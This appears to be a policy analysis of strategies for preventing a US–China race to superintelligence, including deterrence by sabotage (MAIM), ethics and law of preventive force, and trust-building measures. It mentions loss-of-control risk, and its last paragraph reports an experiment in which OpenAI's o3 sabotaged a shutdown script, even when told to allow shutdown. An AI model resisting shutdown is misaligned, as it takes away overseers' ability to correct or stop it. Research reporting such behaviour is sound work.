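Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction in March 2025, think the threat already exists. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and defended the proposal that September with his colleague Adam Khoja. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, set out most of the argument again, which runs roughly as follows:

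1. A state that alone had superintelligence could invent weapons far faster than anyone else. It might even find a way to disarm its rivals' nuclear forces.
2. Rivals cannot rely on its promises. Russia would not feel safe because Washington said that it would use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.
3. If the leading state loses control of its system, the rivals are in danger anyway. They therefore have reason to fear both its success and its failure.
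4. The likeliest route to either outcome is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. A lead of a few months could then become a decisive one.
5. States can sabotage such a project. Frontier data centres are too large and too hot to put underground easily, most AI laboratories have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few vulnerable firms.
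6. Rivals will therefore threaten sabotage, and a state that expects it has a reason to hold back.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. But nuclear deterrence relies on punishment after an attack, while under MAIM a rival would disable the project before it succeeded. MAIM therefore doesn't require the saboteur to survive a first strike, or the victim to know who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

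The argument is partly a forecast and partly advice. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the forecast as countries forcibly stopping rivals from racing to superintelligence because they fear for their own survival. Some readers complained that Hendrycks and his co-authors described what they wanted as inevitable, which might help to make it happen. Even if the forecast is right, that doesn't make sabotage desirable. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) models the contest between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. In the single-round version, the countries sabotage each other, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

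In a single round, states have no time to reward restraint or punish cheating, and the advice in MAIM is meant to make both possible. States would agree on a ladder of responses, so that a minor intrusion did not look like the start of a war. They would tell each other which activities they could not tolerate and accept inspections and other checks on their data centres. They would avoid fortifying AI projects in ways that a rival could take for preparations to break away. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also suggest building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

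Hendrycks and Khoja present the threat of sabotage as a path to agreement. They think governments will not build an inspection system without a strong reason, and that nobody will trust a voluntary halt unless someone can detect and stop violations. The threat would supply both the reason and the means of enforcement. They hope it would hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states had something more stable.

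There is a precedent for asking states to leave their projects exposed. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles, partly so that neither could hope to attack and escape retaliation. They signed it after years of negotiation, when each already had a large arsenal. MAIM needs similar restraint before the rivals have agreed on much else.

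### The objections to MAIM

Critics doubt that states could monitor rivals' AI projects well enough to deter them. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments can't observe foreign projects well and that a sudden advance might surprise them. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, worry that a state with poor intelligence would attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that the danger exists but think the race itself creates it, with or without MAIM.

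That is only a partial defence. Officials with no plan for sabotage may respond to an ambiguous report by waiting for a clearer one. If their government has promised to act, waiting makes the promise look empty. Inspections would reduce the problem, but the threat is meant to secure those inspections, and until it does, the state making it must rely largely on spies.

The critics also say that MAIM has no clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the line is fully autonomous AI research. This is clearer than a word like "AGI", but a foreign government would find it hard to apply. Companies already use AI to help develop its successors, and outsiders may be unable to tell how much of the work people still do. David Abecassis, a co-author of MIRI's draft agreement, argues that the process could take only days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that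 most projections give months or years, and that if those projections are wrong, states could use inspections to set an earlier line.

They add that deterrence doesn't require a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on essential infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tried to take down the power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid went down, whereas an AI company could cross the line in MAIM without anyone outside the company knowing. Vagueness also causes more trouble when the aim is a settlement. A state can stay well away from a vague line if it only has to avoid an extreme act. A Developer that is already doing the research needs to know what it must stop, and whether stopping will be enough.

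A further objection is that sabotage does the Developer too little harm. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as it would lose to sabotage. It might as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails. Abecassis makes a similar point about a rival that is determined to race.

How serious this is depends on what the Objector demands. In the numerical example at the start, the Developer values full-speed research at 14.9, inspected research at 11.5 and a halt at 0. If successful sabotage also leaves the Developer with 0, as the critics assume, continuing at full speed is worth 14.9 multiplied by the chance that sabotage fails. That is more than 0 unless sabotage is certain to succeed, so the threat cannot bring about a halt. It might still bring about a compromise, because the Developer will prefer inspected research once it puts the chance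 of successful sabotage above about 23%.

The calculation assumes that the Objector will leave inspected research alone, that sabotage won't lead to war, and that the Developer places only a modest value on full-speed research. A Developer that hoped to dominate its rivals and valued full-speed research at 100 would accept inspection only if it thought sabotage was more than 88% likely to succeed. Threats of sabotage are therefore least effective against the kind of state that MAIM is most concerned with.

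Hendrycks and Khoja think the threats would be useful even then. A state that expected sabotage mainly in response to autonomous AI research might choose a slower and less risky method. Protecting its project would leave it less to spend on research. If it refused inspections and carried on through several rounds of milder interference, other governments would have better evidence of its intentions and could justify stronger measures. They don't believe a state that foresaw all this would race at any cost. But a state that fortifies its data centres may simply be afraid of sabotage, and its rivals could mistake that fear for a bid for dominance.

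Rehman and colleagues also call the threat to sabotage a rival's project "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these words describe the pursuit of dominance, and that a state threatening sabotage is defending itself. If a Developer is trying to gain power over everyone else, its rivals can reasonably claim to be defending the position they had before. But the argument is meant to apply even if the Developer wants only to cure diseases and make money, because its rivals can't verify that. It would therefore justify force against a capability that the Developer may never misuse. Hendrycks and Khoja expect international norms to become more tolerant of such force as governments understand the danger, but current law is much less favourable to preventive force.

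### Coercive cooperation

In *Coercive Cooperation*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposes a gentler kind of pressure. He thinks advanced AI could help countries build defensive weapons on a huge scale and verify that the weapons were useless for attack. Every major power could then be secure without trusting the others. If one state understood this and its rival did not, it could press the rival toward an arrangement that would benefit both.

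Drexler illustrates the choice with rough payoffs. If both states cooperate, each gains 95. If only one seeks domination, it gains 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek domination, each either gains or loses 100, which averages 0 if the odds are even. On these figures alone, each state does better by seeking domination whatever the other does, so this too is a Prisoner's Dilemma. But cheating on a cooperative rival gains a state only 5 more than cooperating would. If a state caught cheating ends up back in the arms race, with its average value of 0, then a more than 5% chance of getting caught makes cheating worse than cooperating, which is why verification matters so much to Drexler's scheme.

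Drexler says that ordinary coercion seeks concessions, while coercive cooperation helps a rival overcome ignorance, distrust and bureaucratic habit. He prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from Schelling. A threat is a promise to do something harmful that the speaker would otherwise have no reason to do, while a warning is a statement of what will follow anyway from the other side's choice. The state he describes might warn its rival that an unlimited arms race could destroy them both, and that it would have to arm itself more heavily if the rival rejected mutual security.

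A pure warning isn't coercion as defined earlier, because the speaker doesn't propose to make anyone worse off than they would otherwise be. Drexler's method therefore becomes coercive only when the state adds a threat, such as sanctions. He accepts that governments will also use such threats, and warns of their "potentially toxic side-effects". The distinction between warnings and threats is also easy to abuse, since a state that chooses to speed up its own weapons programme can call the result inevitable, though its rival will see a threat.

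The harder problem is deciding what serves the rival. Drexler relies on public analysis, done largely by very capable AI, to show both sides that defence is feasible. He also expects some officials on the other side to agree already. But the two sides may disagree about the danger. In the earlier example, moving from full-speed to inspected research makes the Developer 3.4 worse off by its own estimate of the risk, but about 38 better off if the Objector's estimate is right. An Objector can therefore sincerely believe that it is forcing its rival to accept a benefit, while the rival sees a concession.

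States can also differ in how much they value victory. Drexler acknowledges that his payoffs measure material welfare and may leave out the satisfaction of defeating an enemy or recovering sacred territory. If a state valued victory at 150 instead of 100, even the arms race would be worth 25 to it on average, and it would gain by cheating unless the chance of getting caught was at least 44%. An outsider who tells such a state that it is wrong to care so much about winning is correcting its values and can no longer claim to be serving its interests.

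Drexler includes one useful safeguard by saying that the rival should be free to apply similar pressure in return. This makes it harder for one state to claim to know everyone's interests while exempting itself from the arrangement, though it doesn't establish who is right about the risk.

### The CNAS report and what the press made of it

The most publicised recent proposal for American intervention has little to do with compromise. In a CNAS study published on 27 August 2026, Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, recommended an exercise on stopping a Chinese project. Within two weeks, several outlets had presented the study as a call for air strikes. Wilkins (2026) used the more cautious "consider" in the headline *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, while TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presented the bombing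 as Stokes's advice.

Stokes recommends only rehearsing the decision whether to strike, and a rehearsal could show that a strike would be a mistake. He describes a range of actions. In the passages TechRadar quotes, he says that sabotage by cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and that attacks with missiles and bombs would be the last and most dangerous option. He assumes for the sake of analysis that artificial general intelligence exists or is close, but makes no prediction, although TechRadar wrongly says he treats it as inevitable.

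The alarm had some basis, though. At an online event in early September, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions, which would be a step toward real plans.

Stokes's analysis also weakens the case for using them. He argues that building AGI would not automatically give either country geopolitical dominance, because the country would still have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost, and might fail. MAIM's first premise concerns superintelligence, a more powerful technology, so both positions can be true. But a government that accepted his view would have less reason to risk a war over AGI alone.

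He recommends that the United States set up diplomatic channels with China and put AGI on the agenda, but he does not make intervention depend on whether China accepts an agreement. Intervention would aim to stop China from developing AGI. If China developed AGI first anyway, he wants the United States to be ready to reverse engineer or steal the technology. His proposal is denial as this report uses the term, because the American project would continue and China would get nothing in exchange for stopping.

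In *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It warned that no country's computing centres or power grids would be safe if others could label them strategic threats. Global Times has an obvious interest in making Washington look reckless, but TechRadar, which does not, asked whether the same reasoning would entitle China to bomb American data centres. Supporters of MAIM have to accept that China could threaten the United States too, since they want both powers to be vulnerable. Stokes's recommendations cover only American intervention and name no terms that China could accept to avoid it.

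## The view that preventive threats are wrong and reassurance is the way to a settlement

Under MAIM, the United States and China may each threaten to sabotage the other's AI projects. Many writers on the ethics of war, who had armies and nuclear plants in mind, would say that neither may do so, at least while the danger is distant. They mostly left open what a frightened state should do instead. Several recent papers on AI strategy answer that rivals would have less reason to race if each could show that it was no danger to the other. A person can accept either idea without the other. In the position that combines them, the Objector gives up the threat of force, and both sides try to give each other reasons for trust.

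### Walzer on sufficient threat

Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) argues that a state may strike first when an enemy has shown an intent to injure it, is actively preparing to do so, and has created a situation in which waiting would greatly increase the danger. His main example is June 1967, when Israel attacked Egypt after Egypt had moved its army into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Walzer thinks that Egypt's leaders may not have planned to invade, but that Israel had good reason to fear an invasion.

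Walzer doesn't think a state's growing strength alone justifies war against it. European governments once fought such wars to preserve the balance of power. Britain, for example, joined the War of the Spanish Succession partly to keep the French royal house from uniting France and Spain. Walzer objects that a strong neighbour may never use its strength, so the war may kill people to prevent something that would not have happened.

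MAIM's case for sabotage starts from a rival's growth in power. By Walzer's standard, that growth doesn't justify sabotage without evidence that the rival means to use its power against others. An Objector that fears an accident has even less evidence of hostile intent, since researchers who lose control of an AI system never intended to injure anyone and would be among the victims.

### Luban on the number of wars

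David Luban's article "Preventive War" (2004) defends a similar rule. He thinks the ban on striking first matters mainly because it prevents wars, and he puts less weight on the rights of states. If governments could attack whenever they foresaw a serious danger, war would become routine. Most rivals can describe each other as a future danger, so a general permission would often let both attack. Knowing that the other side had this permission would give each another reason to attack first.

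Jeff McMahan, another philosopher, compares this objection with the main criticism of counterforce weapons, which are designed to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before it can fire them. An enemy that fears losing its missiles has a reason to launch them early. If Washington and Beijing each claimed the right to bomb the other's data centres, both could have the same reason to strike early, because the side that waited might lose its project.

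Luban makes an exception for rogue states, by which he means militaristic states with an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on it, and growing means to do serious harm. He argues that such a state is likely enough to attack that a potential victim need not wait until an attack is imminent. Henry Shue (2005) objected that Luban had largely defended the policy of the Bush administration, which had invaded Iraq the year before Luban's article appeared. Governments also decide for themselves which of their enemies are rogues, so an exception meant to be narrow could permit many of the wars Luban wanted to rule out.

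### McMahan on who may be killed

McMahan's *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* (2006) begins with the case for preventive war. All defence is preventive in one sense, because nobody can defend themselves against harm they have already suffered. An attack in progress matters mainly as evidence that harm is coming, and sometimes other evidence is just as good.

McMahan imagines that you have an illness that will paralyse you temporarily, starting in about a week. An old enemy tells you that he will kill you while you are helpless, and you find a detailed plan in his diary. The police think you are deluded, and only one hospital can keep you alive. McMahan thinks you may kill this man now if you have no other way to survive, even though his attack is not imminent.

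So far the objection to preventive war is only that states rarely have evidence this good. McMahan's more basic objection is that people are liable to attack, meaning that force would not wrong them, only if they have done something to become liable. Similarly, he argues, even if the only purpose of prison were to protect the public from future crimes, it would still be unjust to jail people who had committed no crime, however dangerous they seemed.

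The exception is conspiracy. The law punishes people who plan a crime together, even if they never carry it out, because the planning is itself wrongful. Leaders preparing an unjust war may be liable in the same way. But most of the people killed in a preventive war would be soldiers who had no part in the plan and may not have known of it. McMahan concludes that preventive war can be just in principle but very rarely is in practice.

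McMahan made the same point in *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*. Doyle, a political scientist, had proposed new laws and institutions for dealing with serious dangers that are not yet imminent. McMahan agreed with nearly all of this but said that Doyle had largely overlooked an important moral constraint, which McMahan connected with the idea of a "responsible party". If McMahan is right, even an international body's approval would not make it just to kill people who bear no responsibility for the danger.

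### Whether reckless research fits the exceptions

The usual complaint against a Developer is recklessness, which neither exception was meant to cover. An AI company isn't a conspiracy to kill and has no ideology of violence, though its government might have a violent record.

Luban's permission for preventive force seems to exclude this case. According to the abstract of a Russian edition of his article, Luban (2016), the permission does not cover dangers whose gravity is unconnected with the target's intentional actions, because otherwise it would justify too many wars. This could mean that the target must intend the harm, which would rule out force against a Developer that fears an accident as much as anyone. It could also mean only that the danger must come from something the target chooses to do, such as research, rather than from something like population growth. Even then, the permission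 would apply only if the Developer were a rogue state.

McMahan's theory allows defensive force in more cases. In another essay, "The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing" (2005), he imagines a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. He thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver in self-defence if necessary, because she chose to drive knowing that cars occasionally go out of control. If a careful driver can be liable to defensive force, so can a laboratory director who goes ahead with research after her own experts have warned her of a catastrophe.

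The driver becomes liable to lethal force only when her car is heading for someone. Nobody may shoot motorists who are still in their lane, although each imposes a small risk. A Developer in the middle of an ordinary training run is like those motorists if the risk is tiny, but like the driver who has lost control if disaster is close and likely. The case for force therefore depends on the size of the risk and the quality of the evidence.

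It also depends on the kind of force the Objector uses. The people most responsible for a training run are executives, senior researchers and officials, but a missile that hits a data centre at night would be more likely to kill guards and electricians, and a war would kill conscripts. Sabotage that ruins chips and hurts nobody largely avoids McMahan's objection. Luban's still applies, because rivals could each claim the right to do it and the victim might retaliate with something worse.

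### The Charter and the *Caroline*

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits "the threat or use of force" against another state, so a government can break the law by threatening force even if it never uses it. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that threatening force is illegal whenever using it in the same circumstances would be illegal.

The UN Charter's ban on force has two recognised exceptions: authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence against an armed attack under Article 51. Lawyers disagree about whether a state may act just before an attack, but McMahan points out that nobody seriously doubts that preventive war is illegal.

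Those who allow earlier action usually rely on the *Caroline* case. In December 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River from Canada and seized and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that had been supplying Canadian rebels. An American was killed in the raid. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, later demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He added that even a necessary response must not be excessive.

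A training run that lasts for months leaves plenty of time for deliberation. In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the Bush administration argued that states should adapt the idea of imminence because terrorists and rogue states attack without visible preparation. Some lawyers now ask instead whether a state has reached its last chance to defend itself. That test could help an Objector who learned that a decisive run was about to begin. But an accident isn't an armed attack, so the Objector would still have to explain what attack it was defending itself against.

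International law has a separate plea of necessity for grave and imminent dangers that nobody intended. In 1967 the Liberian-registered tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil before it reached the coast. No state protested, but the crew had left the ship and Britain was not attacking Liberia. The plea can't excuse a breach of the most basic rules of international law, including the ban on aggression, so it would hardly cover a raid on a data centre in another country.

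The law on milder pressure is less strict. At the 1945 conference that drafted the Charter, Brazil proposed extending Article 2(4) to economic coercion, but the other states rejected the proposal. Sanctions and export controls therefore don't count as force, though they may break trade treaties. Whether cyber sabotage counts usually depends on its effects, so physically destroying a large data centre probably would, but corrupting some files probably would not.

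### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

The International Court treats a threat as no better than the act. Many people reason the same way about morality. If it would be wrong to bomb the data centre, it is wrong to intend to bomb it, and so it is wrong to sincerely threaten to.

In "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence" (1978), Gregory Kavka argued that this reasoning can fail. He considered a state that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate against the attacker's population. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would be wrong, because it would kill millions of innocent people and save nobody. But the intention would probably prevent both the attack and the retaliation. Kavka concluded that it can be right to intend something it would be wrong to do.

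He saw that, oddly, a fully rational and moral leader could not form this intention, because she would know that she should not carry it out when the time came. To protect her people, she might have to make herself a worse person or hand the decision to someone more vengeful.

David Gauthier replied in 1984 that the intention to retaliate and the act are either both rational or both irrational, so if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliating, it is rational to carry it out. This removes the paradox but means that a rational leader might kill millions after her own country was lost. John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez also rejected Kavka's conclusion, but they argued in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987) that a person who intends to kill the innocent on some condition already has a murderous will, whether or not the condition is ever met. They didn't think bluffing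 solved the problem, because the officers who would have to fire the missiles must really be willing to do so.

Kavka's argument applies less well to the Objector's threat than to his own example. There, the threat prevents an attack that everyone agrees is a terrible wrong, whereas the Developer denies that its research is wrong, and the Objector may be mistaken about the danger. The threat must also be likely to work, because if it fails, the Objector must either commit the wrong it threatened or be exposed as bluffing.

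The two cases also differ because retaliation after a nuclear attack is pointless, whereas a strike on a data centre might stop the project. An Objector who believes this thinks the strike itself would be justified, so it does not need Kavka's paradox that it can be right to intend an act that would be wrong to carry out. The paradox matters more for threats of pure punishment, such as a threat to wreck the Developer's power grid if it refuses to stop.

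### The trust dilemma

If threats are wrong or too dangerous, rivals need another reason to hold back. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that rivals already have one. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman start from these same assumptions and argue that they make racing extremely dangerous.

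A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack first. AI could overtake every army only if it improved very fast, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. The few people in charge of a successful American project could overpower Congress and the courts as easily as they could overpower China, so the project might end democracy even if it was meant to defend it.

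Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, unlike a Prisoner's Dilemma, each state would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will race. They illustrate this with the payoffs below, with state A's listed first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10; 10 | 0; 2 |
| **A races** | 2; 0 | 1; 1 |

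If both states hold back, neither can gain by racing alone, since its payoff would fall from 10 to 2. If both race, neither can gain by stopping alone, since its payoff would fall from 1 to 0. Both outcomes are therefore stable, and the states have to find a way to get from the bad one to the good one.

The table also shows how much trust they need. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back. A's expected payoff is 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Holding back is better when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

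The 11% depends on the assumption that racing alone is worth only 2. If it were worth 9, A would need to be more than 50% sure that B would not race. If it were worth more than 10, A would race whatever B did, and the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma again. So the argument depends on persuading governments that winning would be nearly as bad as losing.

One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples shows how a state can recognize the danger and still race. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will build. If inspections reduced the chance that China would build one to less than 10%, the same government would hold back.

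Katzke and Futerman think such inspections are feasible. Arms control often fails because inspectors who see enough to catch a cheat also see enough to threaten the state's security. But a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and a state could keep these apart from the computers its army uses. They admit that this would change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. It may already be hard to tell which data centres serve a superintelligence project, since companies use the same huge data centres to train commercial models that might lead to superintelligence.

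Their discussion of enforcement also raises a problem for the whole position. They quote Yudkowsky's proposal for airstrikes and reply that a treaty would hardly need them, because the prospect of a great-power war "may be enforcement enough". But that prospect exists only if states are willing to attack each other's projects. If every government accepted Walzer's rule and everyone knew it, states would have one less reason not to race.

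### When self-interest favours a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model when two selfish states, a frontrunner and a laggard, would each choose to pause. The result depends on the size of the lead, how much the winner gains over the loser, how sure the states are about what it takes to build superintelligence, and how bad they think an uncontrolled superintelligence would be. A state that races accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe.

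When both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause without needing to trust each other. When they think it less serious, both race, especially if they are almost level. In between, they face the trust dilemma, in which each will pause if it expects the other to. In another case, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", a cautious frontrunner pauses and the laggard uses the chance to overtake it.

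Suppose, for simplicity, that a state that races has a 15% chance of catastrophe and otherwise wins, while a state that pauses gets nothing. If victory is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth −*C*, racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*. This is negative once *C* exceeds about 5.7, so the state should pause if it thinks catastrophe would be at least six times as bad as victory would be good.

This result depends heavily on the 15% figure. In the earlier numerical example, the Developer's loss from a catastrophe is 50 times its gain from successful full-speed research, which is far above six. But that Developer puts the risk at 0.5%, and at that risk the loss would have to be 199 times the gain before it preferred to stop. Roussel and colleagues based their figure on surveys of AI researchers, and a government that trusts its own experts may choose a much lower one.

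They find that a pause is easier to sustain when the winner's prize is smaller and when there is moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. They also think the fear of losing control is spreading, and cite open letters and opinion polls. For now, though, they describe the room for a moratorium as limited. The decision would depend on the beliefs of a few leaders and their advisers, which polls of voters don't measure.

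### How a leading state could show restraint

Sometimes the leading state will not stop its research. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could then reassure its rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They say reassurance would serve American interests, because a rival that feels safe has less reason to start a war.

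An aggressive state can make promises as easily as a peaceful one, so Patell and Guest look for actions that an aggressive state would be unwilling to copy. Spending money to show good faith doesn't work, because an aggressive state would gladly pay to avoid an attack while it waited for its chance. Public promises put a government's reputation at stake, but a country that could dominate the world might not care what others thought of it. Even an honest government may change its mind once it has that power, or lose the next election to a party that might not keep its promises.

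They propose several measures that could work in combination:

- US officials could meet their foreign counterparts regularly, both to explain American aims and to learn whether anyone believes them.
- Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Users can often get round such rules, and rivals could not easily check that every model followed them.
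- Special hardware could keep AI systems from acquiring certain dangerous abilities. It may take several years to develop, and a system without those abilities could still help scientists to design weapons.
- Congress could require consultation before a first strike and earlier notice of covert action, which would limit a president who wanted to use the advantage suddenly.
- The Pentagon could give Congress more information about secret weapons programmes that use AI. This might alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons were close.

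A more speculative proposal is an escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the United States would lose if it broke its word. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But the chips might be worth little compared with world domination, and a state strong enough to dominate the world might be able to take them back. Patell and Guest say it seems very unlikely that the United States would agree to this today.

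They concede that none of it would completely reassure a rival who was certain that America would gain overwhelming power and that America wanted to abuse it. Real rivals are less certain. They may doubt that AI can bring such power, or expect to catch up, so a modest increase in confidence might be enough to prevent an attack.

Restraint of this kind addresses only one of the Objector's fears. Limits on how the United States uses superintelligence may satisfy a rival that worries about American domination. But an honest promise to use it well does nothing for a rival that thinks nobody could control a superintelligence. That rival needs limits on the research itself, with some way to check them.

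### Whether fear of losing would cause a war

Reassurance matters most if frightened states would otherwise attack. Analysts disagree widely about whether they would. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to sabotage each other's projects almost as a matter of course, while Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND think a preventive attack is unlikely.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons on both sides. States have often fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive lead. AI could make such fears worse, because governments cannot count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. Each government might overrate its own position and think it could win a war. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, so an AI race would also aggravate the dispute over the island, which is the one most likely to lead the United States and China to fight.

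On the other hand, nobody has seen a superintelligence, and many politicians think of it as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues note that this complacency makes a preventive war less likely and an accident more likely. A campaign to warn governments about losing control could therefore make them more willing to fight. The effect will depend partly on whether a government comes to fear mainly that its rival may soon dominate the world, which gives it a reason to strike, or that any superintelligence may escape control, which gives it a reason to want everyone to stop, including itself.

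They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they think American talk of a race could provoke one. They recommend that states share what they learn about keeping AI under control, as the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing this knowledge makes a rival's project safer and shows some goodwill. A state doesn't have to trust its rival first, because it would suffer too if the rival lost control.

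### What the United States and China have agreed

By December 2026, the talks between Washington and Beijing had produced little beyond September's plan for an incident channel and the unwritten Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions. That understanding does go further than the one Presidents Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

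The incident channel could be valuable in a crisis. If an American AI system escaped and attacked Chinese networks, a quick call might persuade Beijing that Washington had not ordered the attack. But the channel depends on governments reporting honestly on themselves. The understanding on military decisions is even harder to check, because an outsider can't see whether a person or an AI system chose a target.

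Neither result limits the research or lets anyone inspect it. In terms of the trust dilemma, together they give each state only a little more reason to expect the other to hold back. The United States also tightened its chip controls in the same month as the Shenzhen meeting, which gave China reason to doubt American restraint. Chinese officials who already distrusted American talk of safety had little reason to change their minds.

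### The Developer who does not want to stop

Reassurance helps when a Developer races out of fear, but it may seem to fail in the hardest case, where a Developer wants the profits, the cures or the power. That Developer has no reason to stop just because its rivals have become less frightening, and it may even speed up because nobody is threatening to interfere.

Walzer, Luban and McMahan condemn most preventive wars but not every refusal to trade, so the Objector can still use other kinds of pressure. If it controls chips or chipmaking machines, it can withhold them. It can also offer money, technology or a share of the benefits in return for inspections. These methods are slow, and they favour rich countries with something to withhold.

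The Objector can also keep arguing about the risk, and sometimes a small change in the Developer's estimate would be enough. In the numerical example, the Developer prefers full-speed research because it puts the risk at 0.5%. If it raised that estimate to just under 0.9%, and inspection still reduced the risk to a tenth, it would prefer inspected research without any threat. It would not have to accept the Objector's 5%. A Developer that expected much larger gains from full speed would need much more persuading.

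Some Developers will not be persuaded, and then the Objector has to live with a risk it thinks intolerable. Defenders of this view can say that a world in which every frightened government may attack would be even more dangerous. That argument is reasonable for ordinary dangers, but it is harder to accept for someone convinced that the research will kill everyone, because avoiding many smaller wars would not make up for human extinction.

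Even Walzer allows exceptions in what he calls a supreme emergency, when the danger is both extreme and close. He thought Britain could justify bombing German cities early in the Second World War, when it had no other way to prevent a Nazi victory, but not later, once it had other means. An Objector could argue that an intelligence explosion already under way meets this standard, and it would need a smaller exception than Britain did, since it would target machines rather than cities. The Charter would probably still forbid the attack.

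If a government would be right to attack at that stage, it may also warn of the attack beforehand, because it would be threatening something it would be entitled to do. The warning gives a determined Developer a reason to stop short of the last stage, but no reason to slow down before then. And if Abecassis is right that the last stage could take only days or weeks, the Objector may notice it too late to act.

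## The view that the developer should refuse to bargain under threat

On this view, a government should make no concessions to a rival that threatens to bomb its data centres. Even a government that is sure nobody has a right to bomb them must still decide how to respond to the threat. Defenders say that the research ought to go ahead anyway, and that a government that yields to one threat will soon face others. These reasons are independent, so a Developer could welcome limits on AI and still refuse to accept them under threat.

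### The case against limits

A Developer can call the danger conjectural, because estimates of it rest on argument and expert opinion, and the experts disagree widely. It can add that the losses from stopping are easier to foresee. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If faster AI research brought forward treatments that would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean a million more deaths. The tenth is a guess, but the Developer can say the same of a 5% chance of catastrophe. It can also argue that the patients never agreed to a halt, any more than the people at risk from superintelligence agreed to the research.

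A treaty might also put the United States at a disadvantage. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that American law would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. They think limits would favour whoever is behind even if both sides complied, because the leader would have to slow down while the follower caught up.

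They also call verification "almost impossible", because the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email and an inspector would see no difference. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section containing this argument. The section doesn't discuss schemes like the MIRI draft, which would monitor the chips that train a model rather than its later uses.

Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud computing, and to develop AI as fast as possible, instead of agreeing to a treaty. They admit that smugglers and cloud customers already get around the controls. If the United States can't track chips well enough to verify compliance with a treaty, it may not be able to keep chips from China either. But unlike a treaty, denial doesn't need inspectors inside China, only the help of allies.

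As evidence that the danger is real, Dodge and Hochberg cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which o3, an OpenAI model, sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. They say such systems are developing "a mind of their own", yet they think the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one. A better AI may work against a Chinese system, but it doesn't help if it is the one that resists shutdown.

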